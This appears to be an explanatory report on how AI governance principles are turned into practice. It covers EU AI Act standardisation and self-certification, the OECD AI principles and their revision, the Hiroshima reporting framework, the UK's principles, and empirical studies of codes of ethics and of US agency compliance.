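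An employer could collect part of that evidence in a day. Suppose it hides 20 known mistakes among the software's 300 recommendations. The recruiter corrects 12 of them but also overturns 30 of the 280 sound recommendations. That leaves 38 wrong results, whereas accepting every recommendation would have left 20. An inspector who saw only her 42 overrides might conclude that the oversight was working well.

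## Who fills in the detail: technical standards, codes and self-assessment

The AI Act requires effective human oversight, but no article specifies how many of those 20 hidden mistakes a recruiter should catch or how accurate hiring software has to be. Lawmakers left such details to technical standards and most of the checking to the companies that sell the systems.

### Requirements in the law, methods in the standards

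EU lawmakers write "essential requirements", which define the result a manufacturer must achieve or the hazard it must deal with, and leave the technical solution open. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to work out methods for meeting them. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and radio equipment this way for decades. For high-risk AI, the essential requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission requested AI standards in ten areas, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025). JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing them.

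A finished standard takes legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. An annex lists which clause of the standard corresponds to which article of the law.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, lists alternatives to following harmonised standards. A provider can follow "common specifications", which the Commission may adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. It can also use other standards or its own technical solution, but then it has to justify its measures and produce evidence that they meet each requirement, which means more work and less certainty. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* calls the incentives to follow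 harmonised standards "impractical to ignore" for most firms.

### One company, two products

Suppose the company behind the hiring software also sells call centres a program that recognises anger in customers' voices. Both products are on the Act's high-risk list, the first under employment and the second under biometrics.

Article 43 requires the company to assess the hiring software itself, through a procedure called internal control. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements. It also confirms that it designed the software, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. No one outside the company has to see the documentation before the first sale. Lewis and colleagues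 explain that self-certification is enough for the stand-alone uses on the list, with an exception for biometrics.

If the company has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the voice software, it can either use internal control or hire a notified body, an outside certifier that examines the quality management system and the documentation. If the standards do not exist, or the company has followed only parts of them, it must use a notified body.

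Most of the standards do not exist yet, so a company that wanted to certify its voice software today would need an outside assessor. Once JTC 21 finishes its work, the company could do the certification itself. The committee's work therefore affects who checks biometric systems as well as how they are checked.

After a sale, a market surveillance authority that suspects a violation can even demand a copy of the code, and it can take the product off the market or impose a fine. This is the main outside check on the hiring software, but it may come after the software has rejected thousands of applicants.

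### From Article 10 to a check on a dataset

Article 10 imposes a duty to look for bias and correct it. It also requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. *Standardised bias?*, an essay on the article, points out that much of the technical detail is left to standard-setters.

JTC 21 is drafting two standards for this purpose. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the dataset standard will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and it refers to a companion standard for bias. The companion's scope, given in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the provider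 and the employer both want the software to prefer applicants with unbroken careers, they could argue that the resulting shortage of women is not unwanted bias, because the software is doing what they specified. The definition therefore depends partly on what the two companies want, although discrimination law would still apply and the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias.

The Act allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias only when this is "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who chairs the working group responsible for both drafts, asked in his 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, how anyone could standardise those words, and added that help would be welcome.

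Assessors need checks they can use in the meantime. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turned the law into a list of verification activities. Their headings are the expert group's seven requirements and four of the Act's organisational duties: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Under each heading, they broke the legal text into smaller requirements and looked for an established way to check each one. They call a check a "control" if it examines procedures and documents, and a "test" if it examines how the data or the system behave. They also record whether each check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

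Their table on data governance has nine checks, most of them from data protection law. An assessor would ask, for example, whether the company encrypts personal data and whether people can withdraw their consent. None of the checks determines whether the data are representative or correct, which is the main concern of Article 10. Representativeness and bias appear under fairness instead, where the assessor evaluates whether the company has examined its datasets for gaps in representation and verifies that it has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. For both of these fairness checks, Buscemi and colleagues cite an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, because the European standards were unfinished.

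Each step from the article to the check involves a value judgement.

| Step | What it contains | The judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Representative data; measures against bias that may lead to unlawful discrimination | Which harms matter | Lawmakers |
| Draft standards | Metrics for data quality; concepts and measures of bias | Which methods are good enough | Committee members and the national bodies that vote |
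| Specification of the software | The groups to compare, the fairness metric and any threshold | Which bias is unwanted, and how much is tolerable | The provider, sometimes with the deployer |
| Verification | A check that the company applied fairness metrics across protected groups | Whether the evidence is sufficient | For hiring software, the provider again |

Much depends on which metric the provider chooses. As with the expert group's checklist, the provider of the software for the 300 applicants could pass by reporting only error rates. It would also pass by choosing selection rates and recording the impact ratio of 0.70, because the check has no pass mark.

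A stricter assessor could ask why the provider chose that metric. Buscemi and colleagues allow for this question, because they present their list as one traceable interpretation of the law and expect others to adapt it to the sector and the risk. But providers of hiring software don't have to use an outside assessor, so the provider would have to question its own choice.

### Who sits on the committee

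*Setting the rules of their own game*, a 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%. Asked whether this was a fair balance, the European Commission (2025) replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials, far more than usual, were following the committee's work.

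The count probably missed some people. When the committee surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025, 195 were eligible and 146 answered, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). If the committee was the same size a few months earlier, the campaigners missed 52 people. Even if none of those 52 worked for business, companies and consultancies would have had 40% of the places. Industry had a similar share of the expert group, but that group was writing voluntary guidelines.

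Committee members draft the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. In its slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade union confederation said that it can influence a vote only through the national bodies, and that it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It said it hardly ever uses its right to give an opinion on a draft, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". In its view, only "professional" standardisers have the resources to take part.

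Money matters because the work is slow and technical. Lewis and colleagues explain that large multinationals can maintain experienced teams for it, while charities, small firms and universities struggle to keep up. The committee may also adopt international standards, written by experts worldwide, and this further dilutes the influence of the weaker European participants.

Reading a standard can cost money. The German standards body, DIN, sells the draft in its *AI Risk Management* (2026) from €173.40. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but when Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Commission and the standards bodies had not agreed how to respond. Corporate Europe Observatory has since complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the standard-setting process, and the Ombudsman has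 opened an inquiry into the Commission's role.

Business does not always get its drafts through. The quality management draft failed a public enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026, because too few national bodies voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The committee also received 1,288 comments. ETUC does not report whether the opponents wanted stronger protection or less paperwork, so the vote shows only that the committee needs outside support. Consumer groups also have some part in the process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to this standard from the beginning.

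### The delegation argument

In their chapter on the AI Act, Smuha and the legal scholar Karen Yeung raise a more basic problem than the committee's make-up, arguing that the product-safety method does not suit AI. The Act treats an AI system like a measuring instrument or a bag of fertiliser, which a manufacturer can examine in isolation. But software that selects benefit claimants for fraud investigations is part of a welfare office, with its own staff, rules and history. Whether the software respects people's rights depends on all of these, and the provider controls only the software.

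The method also relies on shared knowledge about what is safe. Engineers have tested lifts for generations and largely agree on how strong a cable must be. Lewis and colleagues point out that the management of risks to fundamental rights is far less mature.

Without such knowledge, the Act relies on the provider's judgement. The provider of a system on the high-risk list may decide that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the requirements. If the requirements apply, the provider judges which remaining risks are acceptable and usually certifies that the system complies. Together, these arrangements allow a company to decide whether the rules apply to it, what they require and whether it has met them. Each has some justification, since the provider knows its product best and authorities could not inspect every system before sale. But Smuha and Yeung doubt that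 the Act's oversight and remedies are strong enough to correct a provider that decides in its own favour.

Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, calls it "deeply problematic" that the Commission has delegated public policy to a private body, and says Big Tech is in effect setting its own rules.

Addressing both complaints with one reform is hard. A standard with a fixed fairness metric and a minimum score would leave the provider much less discretion, which should satisfy Smuha and Yeung. But a private committee would then have made a political decision for all of Europe. If the committee avoids such decisions, the provider makes them. Lawmakers could resolve this by setting the limits themselves, as they did with the bans. But they would need to know enough about each use of AI to choose sensible limits, and standards committees exist partly because practitioners know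 things that legislators do not.

### Do standards only set procedures?

People who write standards can reply, with some truth, that they describe how to do something and leave political choices to the law. According to Lewis and colleagues, standards bodies are aware of doubts about their democratic legitimacy and generally deal with ethical issues only in reports that contain no requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (May 2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It therefore sets no limit on, for example, how many people an AI system may wrongly refuse a loan.

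The lawmakers have not decided this either, since Article 9 requires only that somebody judge the remaining risk acceptable. They left the detail to the standards bodies, and the committee passed the central decision on to the provider. The company with 780 wrongful refusals would write its own criteria, follow the standard's procedure and then check its software against those criteria. This still has some value, because a company will find it harder to quietly change written criteria when the results disappoint, and an authority can ask where the criteria came from.

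The committee also cannot avoid value judgements entirely. In the drafts, the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on factors such as how many people it affects, whether the harm can be undone and whether those at risk are under 18. These factors are sensible, but choosing them is a value judgement. The German judges who ruled on hijacked aircraft, for example, refused to give any weight to the number of lives.

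In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The quality management draft of October 2025 says that providers "should consider" consulting people about fundamental rights. An example underneath calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing AI to recruit or manage them. Because the draft says "should", the hiring software company could have consulted nobody and still conformed to the standard. An annex describes how to run a good consultation, including how to find the groups most at risk and tell them the outcome, but it is "informative", so nobody has to follow it.

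The same draft also uses "should" when it recommends that providers identify and reduce environmental damage. Legislators had already left both participation and the environment to voluntary codes. This partly supports the standardisers' reply, because the committee did not demote these values itself and would have gone further than the elected lawmakers by making them compulsory. The committee revised the draft after the failed vote.

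### Three years of missed deadlines

The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and has been waiting for most of them since.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| August 2025 | An extended deadline passes |
| January 2026 | The quality management draft fails its public enquiry |
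| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish a revised version, EN 18286; the Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties start for AI in regulated products |

EN 18286 first gave a presumption of compliance on 14 October 2026, when it was cited in the Official Journal, as recorded by Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced in July that "This standard changes everything". Some sources date the first harmonised standard to October because of the citation.

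EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management. It helps a provider show that it has assigned responsibilities, controls its documents and has a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A provider can do all of this and still sell biased software. The October 2025 draft does not list Article 10 among the articles it covers, so a provider would need the dataset and bias standards to gain a presumption of conformity for its data. As of October 2026, all the other standards were still in development.

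The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. Lawmakers moved the dates partly because the standards were not ready, so job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection. Yet according to the quality management draft, the essential requirements are written so that companies can assess conformity "even in the absence of harmonized standards". The standards are legally voluntary and the duties could have started without them, but lawmakers treated them as a precondition.

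The next deadline may be tight too. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the end of its public enquiry to its citation. DIN listed the German enquiry on the risk management draft as ending on 11 November 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite that standard in late July 2027, about four months before the first duties apply. The bias standard is further behind. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a draft edition dated November 2026. If its enquiry ends early in 2027, companies might get the final text only weeks before they need it. This estimate is rough. The process could be faster this time, because EN 18286 lost time when it failed its vote, but it could also be slower, because people are likely to disagree more about bias than about document control.

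### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026, the European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. Companies may decline to sign and demonstrate compliance in another way. Although the code was written for general-purpose models, Buscemi and colleagues also cite it for three of their checks on high-risk systems. The checks cover whether the provider keeps standardised descriptions of its model and its datasets, and whether it discloses the system's limitations and assumptions.

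The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose providers must assess "systemic" risks. The drafters changed their minds about whether these should include risks to fundamental rights:

- In the first draft, from November 2024, large-scale discrimination was on the list of risks that every signatory would treat as systemic, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.
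- In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies could consider if they saw reason to.
- In the final code, signatories must take fundamental rights into account when they look for systemic risks. But only four risks count as systemic in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

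The final version is stricter than the third draft and weaker than the first. A company has to consider discrimination, but if it decides that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, the safety chapter doesn't require it to assess that risk further.

There is a reasonable case for the shorter list. Small, cheap models can discriminate as badly as the most powerful ones, and the harm usually depends on how people use them, so rules for particular uses may deal with it better. For a general-purpose model inside hiring software, the relevant rules are the high-risk ones, which do not apply until December 2027.

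## The OECD principles and what governments did with them

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, sets out the OECD AI Principles. By the end of 2023, the 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to it. The G20 drew its own AI principles from the Recommendation.

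Like the Commission, the OECD started with a group of experts. More than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and an OECD committee turned their conclusions into a draft.

### Five values and five recommendations

The Recommendation of 2019 had five principles about values:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
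- **Human-centred values and fairness.** Those who develop or use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand and challenge its results.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse.
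- **Accountability.** Developers and users of AI should answer for its proper functioning, according to their roles.

In the other five principles, the OECD recommends that governments invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, create a favourable policy environment, prepare people for changes at work and cooperate with other countries.

Governments can act on the second list much more easily than the first. A finance ministry knows how to fund research, and anyone can check the budget afterwards. To act on the first list, somebody has to work through every step from a value to a measurement. For example, the applicant rejected by the hiring software should be able to challenge the result, but the OECD doesn't say who should hear the challenge. Since a revision in 2024, she should get an explanation of the factors behind the decision only "where feasible and useful".

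### How "human-centred values" left the heading

The 2024 revision also changed the second principle, number 1.2, which is the one that mentions dignity.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
| "Human-centred" in the body | No | Yes |
| Dignity in the body | "freedom, dignity and autonomy" | "freedom, dignity, autonomy of individuals" |
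| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| New subjects | | Disinformation, and use of AI for unintended or harmful purposes |

In its review of the first five years, the OECD (2024) argued that the heading "could better reflect the text". This is fair, since the 2019 text began with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values and never used the phrase "human-centred". The OECD wanted privacy in the heading because generative AI had made it more urgent and the G7 and the EU had made it a priority. It gave no separate reason for removing "human-centred values".

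The rest of the revision suggests that governments were still interested in the idea. It added "human-centred values" to the body of the principle and kept the reference to dignity, and the preamble still calls for a "human-centric approach". When the OECD announced the changes, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, spoke of innovation "with humans at the centre". The phrase lost no legal force, because no part of the text was ever binding, but it is less prominent, and people who read only the headings will no longer see it.

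The OECD added "environmental sustainability" to the first principle because its importance had "grown considerably" since 2019. This was probably easier for the OECD than for the EU's lawmakers, because the addition didn't require any company to measure or pay for anything.

### How the OECD influences governments

The OECD cannot punish a government that ignores its recommendation, but it can make the failure visible. Twice a year, it asks officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies, which it publishes in a database. It also reviews individual countries and, according to its *Inside AI risk management* page, now has an index that assesses their progress. Ministers, journalists and opposition politicians can all see what neighbouring countries have done.

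The OECD also does work that governments would otherwise have to do themselves. It has written a framework for classifying AI systems, which the US standards agency NIST has used, and it tracks reports of harm caused by AI. A small ministry with a deadline has good reason to borrow text that dozens of governments have already accepted.

### A definition that became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example of such borrowing. The OECD revised it in November 2023, as negotiations on the AI Act were ending, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The EU's lawmakers copied the central clause word for word, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments".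 According to the OECD, the Council of Europe's AI convention also uses the definition.

EU lawmakers changed the treatment of autonomy. The OECD says in a separate sentence that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The AI Act makes autonomy part of the definition itself, since a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A company could therefore argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the Act. The OECD's looser sentence hardly supports that argument.

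The definition became law more easily than a value such as dignity, partly because of the timing. The EU institutions had disagreed for years over what counted as AI, and a text that their own governments had just accepted in Paris was a convenient compromise. Companies also benefit from a common definition, because they can decide once whether a product counts as AI. They have less reason to welcome a common duty, which costs money to meet.

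A definition also needs less work than a value word after lawmakers copy it. It separates the software a law covers from the software it does not, so officials can start applying it, even if some cases are difficult. Lawmakers can easily copy value words from abroad into a recital, but if they had copied "dignity" into an article, an inspector would still have needed a norm, a requirement and a test to apply it.

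Governments can also agree on a definition of AI but disagree about how to regulate it. The EU bans some systems that meet the definition, while other governments that endorse the OECD text rely on voluntary principles.

The choice of definition still affects which legal protections people have. If programmers write every rule of a hiring program by hand, the program may not "infer" anything. The AI Act would then not apply, however unfair the rules were, and rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws.

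### Counting policies

The OECD's 2024 review concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on one principle after another. By January 2024 the OECD's database contained 1,020 initiatives, more than 300 of them related to inclusive growth, sustainability and well-being. Of the governments that endorsed the Recommendation, 41 had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017.

These figures measure what governments adopted, mostly as reported by the governments themselves. For principle 1.2, the OECD found mainly non-binding guidelines and projects to reduce bias. A few measures are stricter, such as the compulsory human rights assessment for algorithms used by Dutch public authorities. The OECD also mentions new audit requirements for hiring tools. New York's law is one such requirement. In a count of policies, it would be a success from the day it passed, no matter how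 few employers published an audit.

In the OECD's own questionnaire, some governments answered that the main difficulty was translating the principles into "practical, actionable measures". One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective, especially against the risks of the most advanced systems. The questionnaire is limited evidence, though. The OECD based its chart of the main risks of advanced AI on answers from seven respondents, although 46 countries had endorsed the Recommendation.

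Five years is too soon to expect a complete study of effects. Governments have to adopt policies before anyone can evaluate them, and assessing fairness in hiring across 46 countries would be far harder than in one city. But the OECD notes that few countries have their own arrangements for monitoring and evaluating their strategies. If that does not change, the next review, due by May 2029, will again contain more about policies than about their results.

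### Company reports under the Hiroshima code

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is named after Hiroshima, where the G7 leaders met that year. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD to work out how to monitor organisations' use of the code. The resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which the OECD launched in February 2025, turns the code's 11 actions into questions about matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

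Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a streamlined version, partly to attract smaller firms, and organisations had published another 35 reports by 19 November (OECD, 2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds. The operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school joined them in the second. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year, but Amazon and SoftBank had not updated theirs from 2025. No Chinese company has taken part.

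The OECD analysed the 20 reports available by September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (OECD, 2025). But their ways of identifying risks were "as diverse as the areas of concern", according to *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*. Using different methods may be sensible for the organisations, but it makes their reports hard to compare.

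Outside reviewers were less positive. *Unmitigated?* (2026) cites a review by Bogen and colleagues that found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to verify. The paper argues that the second version of the questions is an improvement, but that organisations still do not have to state which AI risks they face or which measures are meant to reduce each one. For example, a company that sells hiring software could describe its risk committee and testing procedures at length without mentioning discrimination.

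The OECD does not review or verify companies' reports before publishing them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Customers and journalists can still compare companies' published descriptions of their own practices with later events, but only if those descriptions are specific enough to be proved false.

### Due diligence for companies

More practical advice followed on 19 February 2026, the date that Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, gives for the guidance's publication. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business might cause or be linked to, and dealing with it. The OECD (2026) divides the work into six steps:

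1. Make responsible conduct part of company policy and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The guidance covers more of the industry than most AI rules do. It applies to the maker of the hiring software and the employer that uses it, and also to the maker's investors and the firm that labelled the training data. Its sixth step covers redress, which the AI Act mostly leaves to other laws. The OECD also goes further than the EU's lawmakers did on participation. Under the guidance, companies should let the people affected give their views before major decisions, not just inform them.

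The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a "blueprint for compliance" with laws. It lets each company decide which risks matter most in its own case, a "risk-agnostic approach" that the OECD chose to keep the text from becoming outdated. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* objects that the text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". *Unmitigated?* makes a similar criticism of the Hiroshima questions. In both cases, a company can follow the procedure without having to address a particular harm.

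One type of institution can hear complaints that draw on the guidance. Governments that endorse the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run National Contact Points, which promote them and deal with alleged breaches. A trade union could use the new guidance to argue that a multinational had introduced staff-monitoring software without proper due diligence. The contact point could try to mediate and publish its conclusions, but it could not order the company to pay anyone.

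### Britain's five principles

The United Kingdom tried to apply general principles through existing regulators. The government's White Paper of March 2023 set out five principles. They match the OECD's principles less closely than the OECD suggests when it describes them as based on and directly aligned with its own.

| OECD, 2019 | UK White Paper, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No equivalent |
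| Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
| Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Part of transparency: the ability to challenge a result | Contestability and redress |

The British list has a separate principle for the right to challenge a decision, so it is stronger than the OECD's on that point. But it has no principle on well-being or the environment, and it reduces the OECD's long list of rights and values, including dignity, to fairness. The reasons may have been practical, since British regulators already enforced laws on discrimination and consumer protection, but none was responsible for human-centred values.

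The principles were not statutory. Regulators would interpret them for their own sectors and use their existing powers. The government expected to introduce a legal duty later that would require regulators to take the principles into account. In early 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Financial Conduct Authority both responded largely by showing how their rules already covered the five principles.

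If existing law already covers the five principles, applicants have enforceable protection now, while people in the EU are still waiting for the high-risk rules. But the principles then give inspectors little more to enforce, and they do not fill any gap between two regulators' powers. The UK government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but such a law would not in itself give the principles legal force.

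### Dignity and trust in national strategies

Two studies published in 2026 show how far value words have spread. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found 95. They analysed 74 that they could obtain in English, along with strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. They recorded which items from a long list of goals, methods and principles appeared in each strategy.

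| Item | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Almost every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than half mention dignity. Faveri and Bhasin also coded for trust and human-centric AI, but they give no exact figure for either. They found trust consistently present, together with privacy and transparency. They warn that governments that adopt ethical language without substantive commitments risk ethics washing, or looking responsible without changing what they do.

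The numbers support a narrower conclusion. "Ethical use" is a broad heading over ten more specific codes, including privacy, safety and dignity, so it is bound to be more common than any one of them. The figure of 23 counts only strategies that make human rights a goal, and those that treat rights as a principle are coded separately. The study records what governments wrote, so it cannot show whether the 68 that promised ethical use acted on that promise, or whether those that left out dignity protect it through their constitutions.

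Of the regions compared, African countries follow their regional strategy most closely, although it does not bind them. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists use it as a template, much as others use the OECD's texts. In Europe, the Commission's strategy emphasizes diversity and inclusion more than most member states do, while the member states mention human rights more often as a goal. The Nordic-Baltic strategy consists mostly of shared values, which its members act on in different ways.

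*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) examines 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and nine from international bodies such as the OECD and the G7. A single researcher took the principles from the section of each declaration that listed them. The abstract reports "universal adoption" (100%) of well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy.

The study divides the national declarations into four regions and counts a principle as adopted in a region if more than half of the declarations there include it. A figure of 100% therefore means that the principle was adopted in all four regions, not that all 54 declarations contain it. Fairness, for example, counts as adopted in Europe because it appears in 75% of the declarations there. Privacy also counts, although it appears in only 50% of them and should not have passed the threshold. A later part of the article puts accountability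 at 75% instead of 100%. The study also selected prominent declarations and left out Australia's, so its results should not be read as covering the whole world.

The article usefully distinguishes declarative, procedural and institutionalised ethics. Its example is fairness, which can appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism. The OECD's principles would be declarative on this scale, while the Hiroshima reports and the due diligence guidance are closer to procedural. A value can also be legally binding even when declarations omit it. Half of the European declarations do not list privacy, yet the EU's data protection law binds every member state.

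## What studies found when organisations adopted AI principles

Researchers have studied what happened after organisations adopted AI principles by running experiments, auditing public bodies, surveying AI teams and interviewing the people who had to put the principles into practice.

| Method | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Does reading a code change what people choose? | The choices are usually hypothetical |
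| Audit | Did the organisation take the steps it had to take? | Outsiders see only public documents, which may be empty |
| Survey | How common is a practice? | People describe their own conduct |
| Interview | Why did a principle have an effect, or none? | Few people take part, and they choose to do so |

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it is. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was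 based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

Participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on developers' posts in an online forum. In one, they could take code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to create software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

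Several features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against codes. Both groups were told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line appeal rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants read the code once, faced no pressure from a boss or deadline, and reported only what they would do. The code also covers computing in general, not AI specifically.

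The groups were also small. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals with the code chose one of the two options, compared with 46% of those without it. Among students, the figures were 52% and 35%. With 11 dilemmas, a few gaps like this can easily arise by chance, but an experiment this small cannot rule out a moderate effect.

The evidence on codes of ethics is mixed. McNamara and colleagues adapted their experiment from a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. But they cite several other experiments, outside software, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

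A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases. But they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

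### An audit of the US government

A 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 all gave US federal agencies binding tasks as well as guidance. The 2020 order contains nine principles, including that AI should be lawful, safe, understandable and accountable. It also required agencies to publish lists of their AI systems.

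Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went through the three laws line by line and found 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that the government had met each one.

| Law | Implemented | Could not confirm | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 75% | 13% |
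| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The researchers could verify only about a quarter of the requirements. The abstract's figure of "fewer than 40 percent" is accurate but suggests a higher share. The middle column does not prove that agencies broke the law, because they may have done some of the work without publishing anything. But where agencies had a duty to publish a document, its absence is good evidence that they failed to comply.

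Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, and only five had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had the word "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that gave it power over AI, 12 priorities and four planned regulatory actions. Counting plans, as the OECD counts policies, would not show the difference between the two.

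The lists of AI systems were not much better. Of 220 agencies that the 2020 order may have covered, 76% had no list. Many of these are small and may not use AI at all, but even among agencies known to use machine learning, nearly half had published no list. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported in its list that it had no AI, although an earlier report had found some there.

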